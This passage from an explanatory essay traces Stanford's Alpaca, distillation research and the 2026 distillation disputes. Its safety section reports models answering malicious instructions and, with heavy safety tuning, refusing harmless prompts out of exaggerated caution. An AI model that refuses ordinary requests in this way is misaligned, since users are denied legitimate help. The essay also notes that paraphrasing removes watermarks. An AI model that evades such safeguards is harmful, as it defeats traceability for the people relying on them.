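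The 2023 conclusion about facts has held up better. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) trained one teacher model on competition mathematics and another on 809 questions about recent events. Distillation from the mathematics teacher raised the student model's score from 17.41% to 23.88%. The recent-events teacher answered 84.55% of the questions about recent events correctly, but after distillation the student's score on them fell from 11.25% to 9.64%.

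The result depends on how training measures the difference between the two models. Let pₖ be the teacher's probability for token k and qₖ the student's. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL divergence, Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ). The forward version is Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ).

Suppose the teacher gives "Dodoma" a probability of 95%, the student gives it 0.1%, and both put the rest on "Dar es Salaam". Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so "Dodoma" hardly counts. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it pushes the student toward "Dodoma" about 100 times harder.

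Tang and Yang confirmed the difference using invented facts, which no model could already know. A 4-billion-parameter model recalled 11% of them when trained with reverse KL and 54% with forward KL. Fine-tuning on a teacher's written answers, as the Stanford team did, works like forward KL, so it can teach a model facts in those answers. This fits the earlier finding that targeted imitation helped on Natural Questions but broad imitation did not.

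Forward KL can weaken factual recall when the teacher is unsure. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) continued training a 1-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. Adding a teacher's probabilities improved the model's reasoning but left it with worse factual recall than training on the text alone. By then, the teacher was also uncertain about most of the facts the small model still lacked, so its spread-out probabilities weakened the training signal from the correct word in the text.

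A student model can still learn a teacher's style without its abilities. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) argues that student models may copy long reasoning as a writing style, without the steps helping them reach the answer. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found that students can pick up a teacher's overconfidence, and that longer reasoning does not supply a fact the model never learned.

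Gudibande and colleagues' advice to start with a better base model also remains sound, and a better teacher can't always substitute for one. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a large gap in ability between teacher and student can reduce or reverse the benefit. In experiments with four teachers, *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher's overall ability mattered less than whether its scores separated the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones.

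## Licence terms, the public demo and the models that followed

Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research and gave three reasons for banning commercial use. Meta licensed LLaMA only for non-commercial purposes, OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models, and the team had not designed adequate safety measures.

Meta's licence covered the LLaMA weights, OpenAI's terms covered the 52,000 examples, and the team itself was responsible for safety. Later developers could therefore avoid Meta's restrictions by choosing another base model and OpenAI's by finding other data.

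### What OpenAI's terms covered

In March 2023, OpenAI barred customers from using "output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI", according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI still restricts the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic doesn't allow it without permission.

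It isn't clear that Alpaca broke the rule. A free research model doesn't compete for customers in the usual sense, although the team reported that Alpaca performed about as well as one of OpenAI's products. Banning commercial use made it easier to argue that Alpaca was not a competitor.

A contract normally binds only the people who agree to it. Whoever held the OpenAI account had accepted the company's terms, but someone who downloaded the dataset from GitHub might never have done so. Copyright would bind that person too if it covered the text. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued that copyright mostly doesn't protect model outputs, and that US copyright law might override a contract that tries to provide similar protection. They also found that developers had suspended accounts for breaking such terms but had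 not sued for damages or an injunction, which would mean that OpenAI had not sued Stanford by then.

Stanford seems to have changed the licence for the data. In the README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the code is under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, and the dataset is under CC BY-NC 4.0, which doesn't. An earlier version of Stanford's README has only an Apache 2.0 badge and no separate data licence. That version already includes a notice that the demo has been suspended, so the team probably added the data licence after 21 March 2023.

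A company that downloaded the data before the change could argue that it can still use the data commercially, because Apache 2.0 grants permanent rights. But the badge may have referred only to the code. And if copyright doesn't cover the examples, neither licence has much effect on them.

### The case for publishing

Taori and colleagues accepted that malicious people, as well as researchers, would learn from their recipe that a cheap instruction-following model was possible. They thought this might also speed up work on defences, and that academics needed shared data and models for controlled experiments. They concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, but did not estimate either.

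The team then argued that because the recipe was so simple, releasing the data, weights and training code as well would add "minimal further risk". This is the weakest part of the case, because anyone starting from the recipe still has to pay OpenAI, rent chips and get the training to work, rather than just run the finished weights on a suitable computer. Publishing the data also gave OpenAI's text to people who had never accepted OpenAI's terms. By 2 April 2023, according to The Stanford Daily, more than 2,400 GitHub users had copied the repository. Probably few of them would have rebuilt the project from a written description.

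The team had a good argument that someone else would soon have done the same thing. Self-Instruct was already public, and Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, told the newspaper that "the race was on" as soon as LLaMA came out. If Kiela was right, Stanford's release brought the risk forward by a few weeks or months.

### The demo and its closure

To protect the public demo, the team filtered harmful content with OpenAI's moderation API, added a hidden watermark to Alpaca's answers, and made users agree to non-commercial terms that followed LLaMA's licence.

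The watermark came from a 2023 method by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the model chooses a token, the software uses the preceding token to select part of the vocabulary as a "green list", and makes the tokens on that list slightly more likely. A reader sees normal text, but a program that can reconstruct the lists can count the green tokens. Suppose that each list contains a share γ of the vocabulary and that a text of T tokens has G green ones. The program calculates

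z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

If γ is 0.5, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones. Finding 140 gives a z of 5.7, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 100 million texts. A short answer is weaker evidence, and paraphrasing can remove the watermark.

These measures applied only to the demo. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that people could avoid them by running the weights themselves or training a similar model.

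The team shut the demo down on 21 March 2023, eight days after announcing Alpaca. It said the demo had mostly achieved its goal of making the research accessible, and cited "the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". Several news outlets attributed the shutdown to hallucination. AI Business used the phrase "for Hallucinating" in the headline of *That Was Fast*, but the article quoted the team's statement, which doesn't mention hallucination. Gizmodo acknowledged in *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs* that there was "no word about exactly what went wrong".

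The filter was meant to catch harmful content, which would not normally include a wrong answer about the capital of Tanzania. The team had already described hallucination as a common fault when it launched the demo. Hallucinations may have added to its concerns, but they were not one of the two reasons it gave publicly. The data and code stayed online.

### Releasing the weights as a difference

The Stanford team released a weight diff for Alpaca, a file containing the difference between each Alpaca weight and the matching LLaMA weight. Publishing the full weights would have given anyone who downloaded them a modified copy of LLaMA, and Meta was deciding case by case who could have LLaMA.

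If a LLaMA weight was 0.50 and fine-tuning changed it to 0.52, the file of weight differences would record 0.02. Someone with LLaMA can add 0.02 to 0.50 to recover Alpaca's weight. The team's software does this addition for all 6.7 billion weights after the user supplies the LLaMA files obtained from Meta. Without those files, the differences don't make a working model.

Releasing Alpaca's weights as a diff left Meta in control of who could officially obtain LLaMA, but it gave little practical protection. LLaMA's weights had leaked onto file-sharing networks in early March 2023, and the diff worked just as well with a leaked copy. The team also licensed the diff under CC BY-NC 4.0.

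### Models that used Alpaca's data or code

Many people didn't wait for the official weights. Within three weeks of Alpaca's release, Stanford graduate Eric J. Wang published Alpaca-LoRA, a cheaper way to train a similar model. For each large table of weights W, LoRA trains two smaller tables, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. A typical table in LLaMA-7B is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 4 and A is 4 by 4,096, training adjusts only 32,768 numbers, about 0.2% as many.

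According to Wang's project page, the model could run on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, with 4 GB of memory. Storing each weight in 4 bits reduces LLaMA-7B to about 3.4 GB, with some loss of accuracy. LoRA alone isn't enough, because the computer still has to hold the original weights.

Other projects changed the data or the base model:

- Vicuna, from a group led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted Alpaca's training code to longer conversations. The group fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online.
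- Koala, also from Berkeley, combined shared ChatGPT conversations with public datasets, and its developers used Alpaca as a comparison.
- GPT4All, from the company Nomic AI, followed Alpaca's approach with a much larger set of answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo.
- Dolly, from the software company Databricks, used Alpaca's 52,000 examples to fine-tune GPT-J, an older open model.

The first version of Dolly avoided Meta's licence but still depended on OpenAI's text. Databricks wanted a model that companies could use commercially, so it asked its staff to write new examples. More than 5,000 employees wrote about 15,000, and in April 2023 the company released Dolly 2.0 under a licence that allowed commercial use. In effect, Databricks had gone back to paying people to write demonstrations, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT.

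### Adding safety examples

The team's third reason for banning commercial use turned out to be well founded. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 20,000 examples from the cleaned version of Alpaca's dataset, using Alpaca-LoRA's code. They gave the model malicious instructions, such as listing ways to make money illegally, and judged 44 of its first 50 answers unsafe.

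Text-davinci-003 had gone through safety training, but these models picked up little of the resulting behaviour. Alpaca's seed tasks were ordinary requests, so its dataset had few refusals from text-davinci-003. Vicuna learned to refuse some requests because the ChatGPT conversations in its training data included refusals.

To make the models safer, Bianchi and colleagues, who included Alpaca adviser Tatsunori Hashimoto, took 2,000 harmful questions from an Anthropic dataset. They turned the questions into instructions and had GPT-3.5-Turbo write safe responses, mostly refusals. They then trained a series of models, adding between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to the original 20,000.

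Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, roughly 3% to 5% of the data, greatly reduced harmful answers without making the model noticeably less useful. Its win rate against text-davinci-003 on 300 AlpacaEval prompts was 30.2% with no safety examples and 34.2% with 500, a difference that could be due to chance. Its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, stayed at about 77%.

Too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests. With 2,000 examples, it responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" It had apparently learned to react to words like "shoot" and "kill" regardless of what the user meant.

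It also mattered whether the training examples were phrased as questions or instructions. Training on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, gave less protection against harmful instructions, such as to write a guide to doing so. Even the model without safety training usually disagreed with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it would argue for the same claim when told to.

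Bianchi and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to get around the safety training, and they relied partly on automated harmfulness scores. Their results still show that the Stanford team could have made Alpaca much safer at little extra cost. Anyone with the weights could have removed the refusals with further training, but ordinary users would have been better protected.

### Whether cheap copies threatened the leading companies

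Some people saw Alpaca as a threat to the companies that sold the best models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI alignment, argued soon after the release that a company offering access to its model, even through a paid API, lets competitors nearly copy it without doing the same work on fine-tuning data. He doubted that legal restrictions would solve the problem, writing that enforcing a ban on selling such copies was "a legal prospect that's never been tested" and that a successful ban might just move the copies to file-sharing networks.

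In May 2023, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", a leaked memo by a Google researcher. In business, a moat is an advantage that protects a company from competitors. The researcher listed Alpaca among the developments that let independent programmers improve models quickly and cheaply, and predicted that people would not pay for restricted models if free ones were about as good.

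Hashimoto did not expect Alpaca to change the competition between companies. He told The Stanford Daily that much of its performance came from LLaMA, "and so the base language model is still a key bottleneck". The *False Promise* study soon supported this view by showing that models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its style much better than its knowledge.

Yudkowsky's argument has held up better than the memo's. He was mainly concerned with fine-tuning, which Alpaca made much cheaper, and later work on distilling reasoning showed that a model can learn more than style from a teacher model's answers. The memo claimed more broadly that leading companies had no lasting advantage, but someone still had to pay for a strong base model.

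### The distillation disputes of 2026

By 2026, companies with strong base models of their own faced accusations of imitation. That February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers to train competing models in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

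Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies had used resellers who controlled large networks of accounts, replaced any that Anthropic blocked, and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. In some requests, the companies asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

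| | Alpaca | Campaigns described by Anthropic in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount collected | 52,002 examples | More than 16 million exchanges |
| Access | OpenAI's paid API | About 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| Purpose | Academic research | Improving the companies' own models |
| Openness | The team published its method and data | The companies hid their identities |

In both cases, developers trained models on another company's outputs despite terms restricting this. Size distinguishes the cases less reliably than the totals suggest, since DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges were only about three times the number of examples in Alpaca's dataset. The cases differ more clearly in concealment and commercial purpose.

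Anthropic based its accusations on internet addresses, account information and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It did not publish the underlying records, and it had a commercial interest in stopping the practice. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Anthropic also warned that models trained this way are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. The work on Alpaca's data supports that concern when the training examples contain few refusals, but it also shows that developers can cheaply restore some protection.

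The dispute became diplomatic in July, after Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3. White House official Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A Moonshot executive had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to a new design (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). OpenAI's Dean Ball, a critic of the release, accepted that distillation could not account for K3's performance, according to the same article. Other researchers pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

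In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made much broader accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. For comparison, the Stanford team's $500 could have bought at most 25 million tokens. The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share information, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

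The advisory's details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 was released in January 2025, and the listed sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek may have used the newer sources for later versions of its models, but the advisory doesn't explain this. These errors don't disprove the general accusation, but they are a reason to be cautious about the details.

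Anthropic published larger figures of its own that month. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reported that the company had found five campaigns to distill Claude, totalling nearly 200 million exchanges, and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American advisory groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Anthropic agrees that distillation can be legitimate, and says leading companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The disagreement is therefore about permission, how the companies got access, and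 whether the accusations are true.

Some Chinese researchers have used American models openly, much as the Stanford team did. According to AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to fine-tune an Alibaba model. In their November 2024 paper, they warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original research.

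Sources in the same investigation disagreed about how much distillation matters. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

American companies' defences may now be having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that Z.AI had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5. One unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said new US limits on computing power could push the release into 2027.
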